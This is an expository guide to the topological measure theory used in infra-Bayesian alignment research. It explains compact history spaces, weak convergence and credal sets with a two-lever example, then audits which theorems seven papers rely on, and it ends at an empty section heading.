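# Learning topological measure theory for alignment research from the standard textbooks

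## The mathematical objects in learning-theoretic models of agents

Topological measure theory studies measures, such as probability distributions, on spaces with a notion of nearness between points. It developed within probability theory and analysis. A small body of theoretical work on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their users intend, now relies heavily on it. Researchers in this area model an agent as a learner that faces an endless sequence of actions and observations. To prove anything about such an agent, they often have to show that an infinite set of probability measures has a worst member, or that an infinite set of strategies has a best one.

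Most of this work belongs to the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, which aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) argues that such a theory would let researchers prove, inside a model, that a particular AI design is or is not aligned, much as cryptographers prove a protocol secure. Researchers would still have to check that the model's assumptions hold in the real system. Kosoy thinks this is much better than relying on a chain of heuristic steps, any of which might be wrong. Kosoy also doubts that experiments alone are enough, because without a theory it is hard to know how far a result carries over to a new scale or architecture.

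Infra-Bayesianism is the part of the agenda that deals with agents whose hypotheses leave out the truth. A Bayesian agent starts from a class of hypotheses, each a complete probabilistic description of the environment, and the usual guarantees need the true environment to be in that class. For an agent in the physical world it won't be, because the world is far more complex than the agent and contains it. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy comes from some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, and if Bob's strategy does, Alice's assumption is false. Infra-Bayesianism addresses this by letting a hypothesis describe the environment only in part. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor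 and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) uses the property "every other bit is a 0" as an example. Many probability measures have that property, and the hypothesis is the set of all of them.

### Histories, policies and environments

The running example is a machine with two levers and a lamp. At each step, an agent pulls the left lever (L) or the right lever (R), then sees whether the lamp is dark (0) or lit (1). The set of actions is $A=\{L,R\}$, the set of observations is $O=\{0,1\}$, and each step is one of the four pairs L0, L1, R0 and R1. The first step is step 0.

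A *history* is a finite or infinite sequence of such pairs. L1 R0 L1 is a finite history of length 3, and L1 L1 L1 … is an infinite one. The *history space* $X = (A\times O)^\omega$ is the set of all infinite histories.

A *policy* maps each finite history to an action, or to a distribution over actions. For example, a policy for the machine could start with L, keep the same lever after a lit lamp and switch after a dark one. An *environment* maps each finite history and next action to a distribution over observations. In a simple environment, the lamp lights with probability 3/4 after L and 1/4 after R, regardless of the history. Environments can also depend on the past. For example, L might light the lamp only if the previous pull was R.

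The probability of a finite history is the product of the probabilities that the policy and the environment assign at each step. With the policy and the simple environment just described, L1 L1 has probability 1 · 3/4 · 1 · 3/4 = 9/16, and L0 R1 has probability 1 · 1/4 · 1 · 1/4 = 1/16. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) goes from such step-by-step sampling to a distribution over infinite histories "in a natural way", which relies on a theorem about constructing measures.

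### Why the history space is compact

For two different histories $h$ and $h'$, let $t$ be the first step at which they differ, and put

$$d(h,h')=\gamma^{t},\qquad \gamma=\tfrac12,$$

with distance 0 if they never differ. *Belief functions and decision theory* (2020) uses this distance for any $\gamma<1$. The histories L1 L1 L1 … and L1 L1 R0 … first differ at step 2, so their distance is 1/4. Histories that agree for a long time are close.

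The prefix set $[w]$ of a finite history $w$ is the set of infinite histories that begin with $w$. These prefix sets are exactly the balls of the metric. Distances between histories can only be 0, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so if $2^{-n}<r\le 2^{-(n-1)}$, the ball of radius $r$ around $h$ consists of the histories at distance at most $2^{-n}$ from $h$, which are those that agree with $h$ on the first $n$ steps. A ball of radius above 1 is the whole space, which is the prefix set of the empty history. Every open set is a union of balls, and hence of prefix sets. Since there are $4^n$ prefixes of length $n$, there are countably many prefix sets, and they generate the topology.

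A set in this space is open if, for every history in it, some finite number of initial steps is enough to establish that the history belongs to the set. The set of histories in which the lamp lights at some point is open. The set in which it never lights is closed but not open, because no finite run of dark steps rules out a later light. A prefix set of length $n$ is open, and it is also closed because its complement is the union of the other $4^n-1$ prefix sets of that length.

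A space is *compact* if every collection of open sets that covers it has a finite subcollection that also covers it. A metric space is compact exactly when every sequence in it has a subsequence converging to a point of the space, which is an easier condition to use. The interval [0, 1] is compact, but the real line is not, since the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has no convergent subsequence.

A pigeonhole argument shows that the history space passes the test. In any sequence of infinite histories, infinitely many share the same pair at step 0, because only four pairs are possible. Among those, infinitely many share the same pair at step 1, and so on. The shared pairs, in order, form an infinite history $h$. The sequence therefore contains a history that agrees with $h$ on the first step, a later one that agrees on the first two, and so on. The $k$-th of these lies within $2^{-k}$ of $h$, so they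 form a subsequence that converges to $h$.

The argument works only if each step has finitely many possible outcomes. If the lamp is replaced with a counter that can show any whole number, histories whose first readings are 1, 2, 3, … are all at distance 1 from each other, so the new space isn't compact. It is still *Polish*, meaning that it is separable (it has a countable dense subset) and its topology comes from some complete metric, one in which every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close together has a limit in the space. The real line and every compact metric space are also Polish, but the rational numbers are not, because no complete metric produces their topology.

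### Measures and the weak topology

The Borel sets of a space form the smallest collection that contains the open sets and is closed under complements and countable unions. For example, the set of histories in which the lamp lights infinitely often is Borel, but neither open nor closed. A *Borel probability measure* assigns a probability to each Borel set so that the whole space gets 1 and the probabilities of countably many disjoint sets add up. For a topological space $X$, $\Delta X$ is the set of all such measures. One example is the measure under which all four pairs are equally likely at every step, so a prefix set of length $n$ has probability $4^{-n}$. A simpler example is the point mass $\delta_h$, which puts probability 1 on the single history $h$.

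In the *weak topology* on $\Delta X$, measures $\mu_n$ converge to $\mu$ when

$$\int f\,d\mu_n\to\int f\,d\mu\quad\text{for every bounded continuous } f.$$

Some authors call this the narrow topology, as in *The narrow topology on the set of Borel probability measures*, but the definition is the same.

Let $h$ be the history L1 L1 L1 … and let $h_n$ agree with it for $n$ steps and then continue L0 L0 L0 … forever. The histories $h_n$ converge to $h$, so $f(h_n)\to f(h)$ for every continuous $f$, and therefore $\delta_{h_n}\to\delta_h$ weakly. Yet "the lamp lights infinitely often" has probability 0 under every $\delta_{h_n}$ and probability 1 under the limit. Weak convergence means that the expectations of bounded continuous functions converge, but the expectations of other functions need not. The probabilities of prefix sets do converge, because the function equal to 1 on a prefix set and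 0 elsewhere is continuous. On this history space the converse holds: if the probability of every prefix set converges to its probability under the limit measure, the measures converge weakly, since functions that depend on only finitely many initial steps can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely.

### Credal sets

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Brittany Gelb, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong with a single measure. In terms of the lamp, an agent is certain that the lamp has some fixed chance of lighting, thinks all chances equally likely at the start, and updates by Bayes' rule. In fact the lamp is lit for 1 step, dark for 2, lit for 4, dark for 8, and so on. At the end of each long run, the agent gives probability close to 2/3 to the outcome it has just been seeing, but the next run is twice as long and consists entirely of the other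 outcome. More data never helps, because no fixed chance fits this pattern.

A *credal set* over $X$ is a nonempty, convex, weakly closed set of probability measures on $X$, and $\square X$ is the set of all such sets. The philosopher Isaac Levi named these sets, and models of this type have a long history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*.

Suppose an agent believes that after L the lamp lights with a chance between 0.4 and 0.9, which may vary with the past in any way at all, and that after R the chance is exactly 0.5. Fix a policy that picks a definite action after each history. The belief then corresponds to the set of measures $\mu$ under which the actions follow the policy and, for every finite history $w$,

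$$0.4\,\mu[wL]\le\mu[wL1]\le 0.9\,\mu[wL],\qquad \mu[wR1]=0.5\,\mu[wR].$$

Here $[wL]$ is the set of histories that begin with $w$ and continue with the action L. These conditions are linear in the probabilities of prefixes, so the set of measures that satisfy them is convex. The set is weakly closed because prefix probabilities converge when measures converge weakly. It is nonempty because the measure for a lamp with chance 0.5 at every step satisfies every condition.

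Replacing "at least 0.4" with "more than 0.4" makes the set no longer closed for any policy that pulls L at some point, because chances of 0.41, 0.401, 0.4001, … converge to 0.4, which the set excludes. The condition "either 0.4 at every pull of L or 0.9 at every pull of L" gives a set that isn't convex, because it leaves out mixtures of the two. Requiring sets to be closed and convex loses little here, since for a bounded continuous reward, adding all mixtures and limits to a set of measures does not change the lowest expected reward that the set allows.

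Credal sets are the simple case of the theory. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general object that attaches a scale factor and an offset to each measure. The offset records the value of branches that an observation has ruled out, so that the agent's preferences afterward stay consistent with its earlier plan. Newcomers can leave the general object aside for a while. Gelb's five-part sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* stays with credal sets until its last part, and Diffractor and Kosoy now recommend it over their own introduction, whose notation is obsolete.

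### The worst-case decision rule

With a set of measures there is no single expected reward to maximise. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define the expectation of a function $f$ under a credal set $\Psi$ as the lowest one available:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f]:=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_\mu[f].$$

Let $\Lambda(\pi)$ be the credal set that follows from policy $\pi$, and let $U$ be the reward of an infinite history. The value of the policy is $V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\Lambda(\pi)}[U]$, and the rule is to choose a policy with the highest value. If $U$ is a loss instead of a reward, the minimum and maximum swap.

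For the lever machine, let $U(h)=\sum_{t\ge 0}2^{-(t+1)}o_t$, where $o_t$ is 1 if the lamp is lit at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Rewards then lie between 0 and 1, and earlier light counts for more. Under the belief above, always pulling L has a worst case of 0.4 and always pulling R guarantees 0.5, so the rule selects R. A Bayesian who spread credence evenly over fixed chances from 0.4 to 0.9 would expect 0.65 from L and pull L instead. Which choice is sensible depends on whether there was any basis for the even spread.

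Gelb argues for the rule with a betting game. Omega, a very good predictor, chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask, and each answer is yes with probability 1/2. A correct bet wins 1.10 dollars and a wrong one loses 1 dollar. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that how he bets cannot affect the true answers, finds both bets favourable and accepts. But he is right on both questions only a quarter of the time. Otherwise Omega can pick a question he gets wrong, so he loses about 48 cents per round on average (0.25 · 1.10 − 0.75 · 1 = −0.475). Ingrid's credal set includes every way in which Omega's choice might depend on the answers. She refuses to bet because any plan to bet has a negative worst case in that set, while refusing is worth zero.

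Worst-case reasoning could make an agent timid, a worry to which Appel and Kosoy have a partial answer. An environment can satisfy several hypotheses at once. If a learner does well relative to every hypothesis in its class, its average reward will be at least about what the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. For example, if "L lights the lamp with chance at least 0.8" is in the class and is true, the learner will average roughly 0.8 or more per step, even though vaguer hypotheses are also true. The learner is then pessimistic only about what no true hypothesis in the class specifies. This requires a good class of hypotheses for which such a learner exists.

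### When a worst case and a best policy exist

Aryal and colleagues represent each belief by a finite list of extreme points, so finding the worst case means comparing finitely many numbers. This doesn't work in general for infinite histories, so the "min" in the definition needs to be justified.

Compactness ensures that a worst case exists when $U$ is continuous. If $X$ is a compact metric space, so is $\Delta X$ with the weak topology. A credal set is a closed subset of $\Delta X$ and therefore compact. The map $\mu\mapsto\mathbb{E}_\mu[U]$ is continuous by the definition of the weak topology, and a continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its minimum.

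Both conditions matter. Let the reward be $2^{-t}$ if the lamp first lights at step $t$, and 1 if it never lights, and let the credal set be all of $\Delta X$. Measures under which the lamp lights later and later push the expected reward towards 0, but no measure reaches 0, so there is no worst one. This happens because the reward jumps at the histories in which the lamp stays dark. With the counter in place of the lamp, there may be no worst measure even when the reward is continuous. If the reward is $1/(n+1)$ when the first reading is $n$, the expected reward can again get arbitrarily close to 0 but never reach it.

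If two policies act alike on all histories shorter than $n$, then in any one environment they give every prefix of length $n$ the same probability. Two infinite histories with the same first $n$ steps differ in reward by at most $\sum_{t\ge n}2^{-(t+1)}=2^{-n}$. The expected rewards of the two policies therefore differ by at most $2^{-n}$ in every environment, and so do their worst-case expected rewards. For example, policies that agree for ten steps differ in value by less than 0.001. This argument assumes that both policies face the same set of environments. For a more general map from policies to credal sets, the continuity of the value needs a separate proof.

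The lever machine therefore has an optimal policy. A deterministic policy chooses L or R for each of countably many finite histories, and applying the earlier pigeonhole argument to a list of those histories shows that the space of such policies is compact. Value is continuous on this space, so some policy attains the maximum. If value is not continuous, an optimal policy may not exist. For example, suppose the agent receives a reward of $1-2^{-t}$ for first pulling R at step $t$, and zero if it never pulls R. Waiting one more step before first pulling R always increases the reward, but never pulling it gives zero reward, so no policy is optimal.

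### What topology adds to ordinary measure theory

Ordinary measure theory needs only a collection of measurable sets. That is enough to define the expected reward under one measure, or to compare the expected rewards under two. It also supplies a distance, total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two measures give to the same event. But total variation does not depend on which histories are close. Point masses on two different histories are always at distance 1, even if the histories agree for a million steps. An infinite sequence of point masses on distinct histories therefore has no convergent subsequence, so $\Delta X$ is not compact under this distance.

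The weak topology compares measures only by their integrals of continuous functions, so more sequences converge and compactness is restored. However, rewards must then be continuous. Discounted reward is continuous by the $2^{-n}$ bound, but long-run average reward is not, because two histories can agree for a million steps and still have averages of 0 and 1. A theory of agents that care about the distant future as much as the present could not use this part of the argument.

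Five textbooks between them contain most of the theorems behind such proofs:

- Patrick Billingsley's *Convergence of Probability Measures* covers weak convergence on metric spaces, with a probabilist's applications in view.
- Alexander Kechris's *Classical Descriptive Set Theory* covers Polish spaces, their Borel sets and the measures on them.
- Cédric Villani's *Optimal Transport: Old and New* covers the cost of moving one measure onto another, and the distances that come from it.
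- Charalambos Aliprantis and Kim Border's *Infinite Dimensional Analysis* covers convex sets, spaces of measures and set-valued maps, in a form that economists use.
- Vladimir Bogachev's *Measure Theory* is a two-volume reference work whose second volume treats measures on topological spaces.

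## Which theorems the papers use

Those five books run to thousands of pages, and any one paper uses a small part of them. Before opening a textbook, a newcomer who has already picked a paper can go through it and mark the theorems it uses. This section lists those theorems for seven works on credal sets and their generalisations, written between 2017 and October 2026.

### How to audit a paper

The audit has three steps:

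1. List every space in the paper: actions, observations, histories, policies, hypotheses, beliefs. Next to each, write whether it is finite, compact or only Polish, and what convergence means there.
2. Mark every "compact", "closed", "exists" and "measurable". Mark "min", "max", "argmax" and "choose" too, since each contains an unstated "exists".
3. Write down the theorem behind each mark, and note whether the authors name it or use it silently.

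In these works "compact" mostly rests on two facts. Infinite sequences of choices from compact sets form a compact space (Tychonoff's theorem), and ΔX is compact when X is. "Closed" usually means that the next step takes a limit, which has to stay in the set. "Exists" varies the most of the four words, since it may rest on a theorem about maxima, fixed points or separating hyperplanes. "Measurable" tends to appear where one has to pick an object for every history and be able to integrate the resulting function.

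The unstated "exists" deserves the most suspicion. Appel and Kosoy measure how far a credal set Ψ is from fitting inside another credal set Φ by

$$D(\Psi\to\Phi):=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\min_{\nu\in\Phi}D(\mu,\nu),$$

where D is usually the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two densities and lies between 0 and 1. With finitely many outcomes, both the minimum and the maximum exist, because the distance is continuous and credal sets are closed and bounded.

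Now suppose the lamp can have any brightness in [0, 1]. For n ≥ 2, let $\mu_n$ give probability 1/n to brightness 0 and the rest to brightness 1/n. Let Ψ be the smallest credal set that contains every $\mu_n$, and let Φ contain only the point mass at 0. The Hellinger distance from μ to that point mass is $\sqrt{1-\sqrt{\mu(\{0\})}}$. Every measure in Ψ gives brightness 0 a positive probability, so every distance is below 1, but the distances of the $\mu_n$ approach 1, so there is no maximum. Weak compactness doesn't guarantee a maximum here because the $\mu_n$ converge weakly to the point mass while moving away from it in Hellinger distance. Reading "max" as "supremum" fixes the definition.

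### One paper in full

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) studies a forecaster that sees an endless sequence of observations and, after each one, announces a probability measure over the whole sequence. An incomplete model is a convex set of such measures. Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that contains the true measure. For example, suppose every second observation copies the one before it, and the others follow no pattern. The forecaster comes to expect the copying, even though it may never learn to predict the rest.

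Convergence here is in the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance, rescaled at every step. Without the rescaling, the theorem would be trivial. Every forecast must agree with the observations so far, so any two forecasts get closer in the original distance as their shared past grows.

The papers use only a few spaces. Each observation comes from a compact Polish space, meaning a compact space whose topology comes from a metric. The space of infinite sequences of observations is then compact by Tychonoff's theorem, and the space of measures on it is also compact. Kosoy uses both facts without naming a theorem. The bets form a space of continuous functions, which is Polish but not compact.

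Bets come in because Kosoy treats the forecast as the price in a prediction market. A gambler's bet is a continuous function β(μ, x) of the forecast μ and the outcome x, and it pays

$$\beta(\mu,x)-\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mu}[\beta(\mu,x')].$$

The first important existence result is that for every bet β there is a forecast μ against which the bet can't win. It is a lemma in Appendix A of *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017). The bet pays β(μ, ·) minus its expected value under μ, so it pays zero on average according to the forecast. The lemma's μ puts all its probability on outcomes where β(μ, ·) is largest, so the expected value equals the maximum and no outcome pays more than zero.

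The difficulty already appears with a single pull of a lever. Let p be the forecast probability that the lamp lights, and let the bet be worth 0.6 − p if it lights and 0 if it stays dark. If p is below 0.6, "lit" is worth more, so the forecast should be 1, which contradicts p being below 0.6. If p is above 0.6, "dark" is worth more, so the forecast should be 0, which is also a contradiction. At p = 0.6 the outcomes tie, so every forecast is acceptable, including 0.6. If the bet's value on "lit" instead jumped from 1 to −1 as p reached 0.6, no forecast would work.

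For general spaces, Kosoy gets the forecast by citing by name the Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan theorem, a fixed-point theorem for correspondences on compact convex sets. The theorem requires the correspondence to be "closed", which means that if forecasts $\mu_n$ converge to μ, and measures $\nu_n$ that are acceptable replies to them converge to ν, then ν must be an acceptable reply to μ. Kosoy calls this easy to see, and it is once the reader notices that β is continuous on a compact space. The functions β($\mu_n$, ·) therefore converge uniformly, so both the expectation and the maximum pass to the limit.

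The forecaster also needs a measurable rule that picks one forecast for each history and bet, since several forecasts may defeat the same bet. Kosoy names the Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem, which provides a measurable selection when each set of candidates is closed and nonempty and the sets vary measurably. To check the last condition, Kosoy shows that, for any open set of forecasts, the pairs of history and bet with an acceptable forecast in that set form a Borel set. This step also uses compactness without mentioning it, because the projection of a closed set along a compact space is closed, which can fail if the space is not compact.

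The remaining named tools are:

- the Hahn–Banach separation theorem, which yields gamblers that profit whenever the true measure satisfies a given model
- further selection theorems, which make the separating function depend regularly on the forecast
- the disintegration theorem, which supplies conditional probabilities given the observations so far
- martingale theory, which turns bounded profits into convergence.

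The proof relies on two theorems by other authors, which are listed in Appendix D, so a newcomer would benefit from reading that appendix early. According to a footnote, the measurable sets of histories are the universally measurable sets, a larger collection than the Borel sets, and one lemma depends on this.

Other parts of the proof look difficult but need no topology. For example, Kosoy merges countably many gamblers into one to defeat them all at once, a step that requires only convergent series. For each gambler and each positive whole number b, a copy of the gambler with its total losses capped at b gets weight $b^{-3}$, so the gambler's copies together can lose at most $\sum_b b^{-2}=\pi^2/6$. Gambler k then gets weight $(k+1)^{-2}$, so the merged gambler can lose at most $\pi^4/36$.

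### The compact setting

Kosoy's forecasting paper belongs to the compact setting, where histories or outcomes form a compact metric space. Two works from 2025 belong there too.

The first is the set of proof sections that accompany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. There are finitely many actions and observations, so the history space is compact, as it is for the lever machine. Gelb shows that for a continuous loss and a prior over hypotheses, the optimal policies form a nonempty closed set. Gelb also shows that if some policy can learn every hypothesis in a countable class, then a policy that is optimal for a prior with positive weight on each hypothesis learns them too. Another section shows that with finitely many states and actions and geometric discounting of losses, some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

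Gelb names Tychonoff's theorem, the Heine–Cantor theorem (a continuous function on a compact metric space is uniformly continuous), dominated convergence and Fubini's theorem. Gelb also refers readers to Villani's book for a fact about the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance, and to N. L. Carothers's *Real Analysis* for the fact that Lipschitz functions can approximate any continuous function on a compact metric space. Again, the unnamed theorem is that ΔX is compact. Gelb defines credal sets as compact, but a reader who defines them as closed needs this theorem to prove they are compact.

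In one line of the section on states, Gelb moves a maximum over measures inside an expectation over histories of length n, which amounts to choosing a worst continuation for each history. There are finitely many such histories, so one can make the choices one at a time. With a continuum of observations, the choices would have to form a measurable function, and this step would need a selection theorem like the one in Kosoy's paper.

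In the other 2025 work, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy consider an agent that chooses an action in each of T rounds. A hypothesis assigns each action a credal set over outcomes, and an adversary who knows the full history may pick any measure from that set. Regret is the gap between the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees for the best action and the reward the agent gets. Appel and Kosoy bound it with a quantity that measures how much reward an agent must give up to tell similar hypotheses apart. Their upper and lower bounds do not match, but together they determine which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow no faster than T^c for some c < 1.

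For an agent that plays T episodes of length H with S states and A actions, the theory also gives a regret bound of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ up to logarithms. The best earlier bound was $H^2\sqrt[3]{SAT^2}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is better once T exceeds $S^7A/H^6$. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$.

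The theorem to know here is Sion's minimax theorem, which lets you swap a minimum and a maximum under convexity and compactness conditions. Appel and Kosoy apply it on compact convex Polish spaces. They estimate the true hypothesis by imitating a prediction market, as Kosoy did in 2017. They cite no measure theory textbook, and their references are mainly to work on bandits, reinforcement learning and prediction, so a newcomer who needs the topology will have to look elsewhere.

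### The Polish setting

*Infra-Bayesianism*, the original sequence of posts on the theory, contains two long posts on its basic objects, with separate proof sections. Kosoy wrote them with Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor. Both deal with infradistributions, the general beliefs that attach a scale factor and an offset to each measure. *Basic Inframeasure Theory* assumes a compact metric space, while *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory* allows any Polish space.

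Dropping compactness made sense because it excludes examples such as the whole-number counter and because updating may not preserve it. If an observation has likelihood L(x) at the point x, with L continuous, the points that remain possible are those where L(x) > 0. These points form an open set, and an open subset of a compact space is often not compact, though it is always Polish.

This requires an extra condition. Measures on the counter can put their probability on larger and larger readings, so a closed set of measures need not be compact. Appel and Kosoy therefore require that for every ε > 0, some compact set accounts for all but ε of the belief. For a credal set, this means that every measure in it gives the compact set a probability of at least 1 − ε. The set of all measures on the counter doesn't satisfy this condition, but the set of those with an average reading of at most 10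 does, because a reading above 10/ε then has probability below ε.

This condition comes from Prokhorov's theorem, which characterises the sets of measures with compact closure. It is the most important theorem the papers use, but Appel and Kosoy apply its criterion several times as a known fact without naming the theorem, so a newcomer who searched the proofs for "Prokhorov" could conclude that it was unnecessary.

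Some named theorems are less necessary than they look. At the start of the proofs, two bounded continuous functions f and f′ differ by at most ε on a compact set C. Appel and Kosoy want a continuous function that equals f′ on C, stays within ε of f everywhere, and is no further from f′ than f is. At each point the allowed values form an interval, and they use Michael's selection theorem, which picks values continuously from closed convex sets under a condition on how the sets vary. But the formula

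$$f''(x)=\max\bigl(f(x)-\varepsilon,\ \min(f'(x),\,f(x)+\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

does the job. It moves f′ towards f just far enough to come within ε, and it leaves f′ alone where the two are already that close. A newcomer can follow this lemma without learning Michael's theorem. It is worth asking of any named theorem whether the case at hand is easier than the general one.

The main duality theorem describes an infradistribution in two equivalent ways, as a set of measures with offsets and as a rule that gives each bounded continuous function its worst-case value. The proof cites the Hahn–Banach theorem by name and refers to Wikipedia for properties of convex functions. It also uses the Fenchel–Moreau theorem without naming it, which recovers a suitable convex function from the linear functions below it. A later proof uses Tietze's theorem, which extends a continuous function from a closed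 set to the whole space.

The duality proof also contains a small error, found in the audit. Appel and Kosoy treat the finite signed measures as the full dual of the bounded continuous functions, meaning all continuous linear maps from those functions to the real numbers. This is correct on a compact metric space but false on the counter, where some of these maps give the constant function 1 the value 1 yet ignore any change in a function's values at finitely many readings. No measure can do this. The theorem still holds because the condition on compact sets excludes such maps, but the proof has to use that condition earlier than it currently does.

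The extra work leads to useful results in two later proof sections. *LBIT Proofs 6*, whose initials stand for the title of the second post, proves that a natural distance between infradistributions agrees, up to constant factors, with the Hausdorff distance between the corresponding sets. The Hausdorff distance is small when every point of each set is close to some point of the other. *LBIT Proofs 7* proves that the space of infradistributions is complete and has a countable dense subset. The infradistributions over a Polish space therefore form a Polish space, so general theorems about Polish spaces apply to them too.

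### The finite setting

In the remaining three works, beliefs are vectors in a finite-dimensional space or depend on finitely many numbers. These works need much less topology, even when there are infinitely many outcomes.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy's 2024 thesis, introduced the bandit version of the problem that Appel and Kosoy later generalised. In each round, an agent pulls one of a set of arms, each with an unknown credal set over outcomes. For hypotheses of a linear form, Kosoy gives an algorithm whose regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy also proves lower bounds on regret in terms of the dimension of the hypothesis class and two geometric parameters. Appel and Kosoy reduced the dependence on the dimension from quadratic to linear.

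The background chapter takes many of its regret theorems, along with their theorem numbers, from a textbook on bandit algorithms. Kosoy also names the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which bounds how far a sum of random terms strays from its expected course when later terms can depend on earlier ones. Several appendices concern angles between subspaces and convex bodies such as balls, simplices and polytopes, so convex geometry would prepare a reader for them better than topology.

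Kosoy uses two more theorems without stating them. The first is the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which builds one measure on infinite sequences from a Markov kernel for each step. Kosoy needs it to get from sampling to a distribution over infinite histories because rewards can be any number in [−1, 1]. The second is a selection theorem. Kosoy requires policies to be Borel measurable, and the algorithms on which the thesis builds select an arm with the highest optimistic estimate. One can break ties among finitely many arms by taking the first on a list, but with a continuum of arms, one needs the selection theorem to show that a measurable way to break ties exists.

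Kosoy and Pathak ask which of these problems a computer can solve efficiently. In the case they solve, arms and outcomes lie in Euclidean balls. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm x to the average outcome m, and the credal set for x contains every measure whose average satisfies them. Under a condition that keeps the solutions from merely grazing the outcome ball, their learner runs in polynomial time and has regret of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. Several small generalisations are NP-hard, so they are unlikely to have an efficient learner.

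Each of these credal sets contains infinitely many measures on infinitely many outcomes. Because the reward is linear, the expected reward depends only on the average outcome, so finding a worst measure reduces to finding a worst point in a ball. For example, let the arm x be a number in [−1, 1], let outcomes be points of the unit disc, and suppose that under the hypothesis the average outcome has first coordinate x/2. The possible averages form a vertical chord of the disc. If the reward is the sum of the coordinates, the worst case is the bottom of the chord, where the expected reward is $x/2-\sqrt{1-x^2/4}$. This is largest at x = 1, where it is about −0.37. The only topological fact used is that a continuous function has a minimum on a closed bounded set.

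The proof that learning is possible is similarly concrete and uses linear algebra and probability inequalities. In a simpler version of the algorithm, the learner pulls one arm $n$ times, averages the outcomes, and uses an ellipsoid to record which averages it has found to be possible. Averaging leaves noise of about $1/\sqrt n$, and the ellipsoid needs few updates because each one enlarges its volume by a constant factor. The regret is of order $n+T/\sqrt n$, so choosing $n=T^{2/3}$ gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

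Aryal and colleagues go furthest in this direction because they had to write a program. Their agent compares a finite list of policies and a finite list of extreme points. They use, but don't state, the theorem that a linear function on a polytope reaches its minimum at an extreme point. Updating is also linear and creates no new extreme points, so the list of extreme points stays finite.

In the experiments, the agent chose between two arms, and in risky worlds the better-looking arm occasionally lost 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, the agent suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1% suffered one in 65% of runs, while a Bayesian agent with the correct prior did as well as the new agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the new agent's caution raised its median regret to 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with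 the correct prior. Readers don't need topology to follow these results, and the paper cites no measure theory textbook.

### The results side by side

| Work | Setting | Theorems named | Theorems used silently | Textbooks cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, 2017 | Compact | Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan; Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski; Hahn–Banach; disintegration; two more in Appendix D | Tychonoff; compactness of ΔX; closed projections | A textbook chapter on forecasting |
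| Inframeasure posts, 2020 | Compact, then Polish | Michael; Hahn–Banach; Tietze | Prokhorov; Fenchel–Moreau | Peter Walley's book on imprecise probabilities; Wikipedia for convex functions |
| Kosoy, 2024 | Finite | Azuma–Hoeffding; known regret bounds | Ionescu-Tulcea; measurable selection | A textbook on bandit algorithms |
| Gelb's proof sections, 2025 | Compact | Tychonoff; Heine–Cantor; dominated convergence; Fubini | Compactness of ΔX | Villani; Carothers |
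| Appel and Kosoy, 2025 | Compact | Sion | Compactness of ΔX | None on measure theory |
| Aryal and colleagues, 2026 | Finite | None from topology | Linear functions reach their minimum at a corner | Walley; a reinforcement learning textbook |
| Kosoy and Pathak, 2026 | Finite | Known lower bound for linear bandits | Continuous functions have a minimum on closed bounded sets | Walley |

Three works fall in the finite setting, three in the compact setting and one in the Polish setting. This count treats the inframeasure posts as a single work and classifies them by their more general half. Each work is labelled by the hardest kind of belief its proofs have to handle. Kosoy and Pathak would belong with the compact works if the label depended on outcome space alone, but that would mislead a newcomer about what to study.

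Seven works are too few to show how common each setting is. Even if they were a random sample of the field, finding one that uses a Polish setting would give an exact 95% confidence interval for the true share of under 1% to about 58%. They aren't a random sample, since Kosoy wrote or co-wrote five of them, Gelb's proof sections partly rework proofs from the original sequence, and Aryal and colleagues implement the same theory. A different group working on similar questions might rely on other theorems. Both works from 2026 use finite settings, which could reflect a turn towards computation or just the choice of works.

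In all four works in the sample that go beyond the finite setting, the arguments depend on the compactness of sets of measures, though the theorem that establishes it is mostly left unnamed. That theorem is safer to learn first than any of the selection theorems, even though their names are more conspicuous. A reader interested only in algorithms with finitely many parameters could postpone most of the topology and study convex geometry and probability inequalities.

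The type of space is still only a rough guide to difficulty. Kosoy's 2017 paper relies on measurable selection even though all its spaces are compact, while the first lemma in the proofs for Polish spaces needs only a maximum and a minimum of continuous functions.

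## What to know before opening the five books

None of the five books is on Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023), a self-study list for people who want to work on the agenda. Its general mathematics section has eight books, on subjects from computational complexity to category theory. Two of them prepare a reader for measures on infinite histories: Kreyszig's *Introductory Functional Analysis with Applications* (Kosoy particularly recommends chapters 1 to 4) and Durrett's *Probability* (chapters 4 to 6).

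### What the recommended chapters supply

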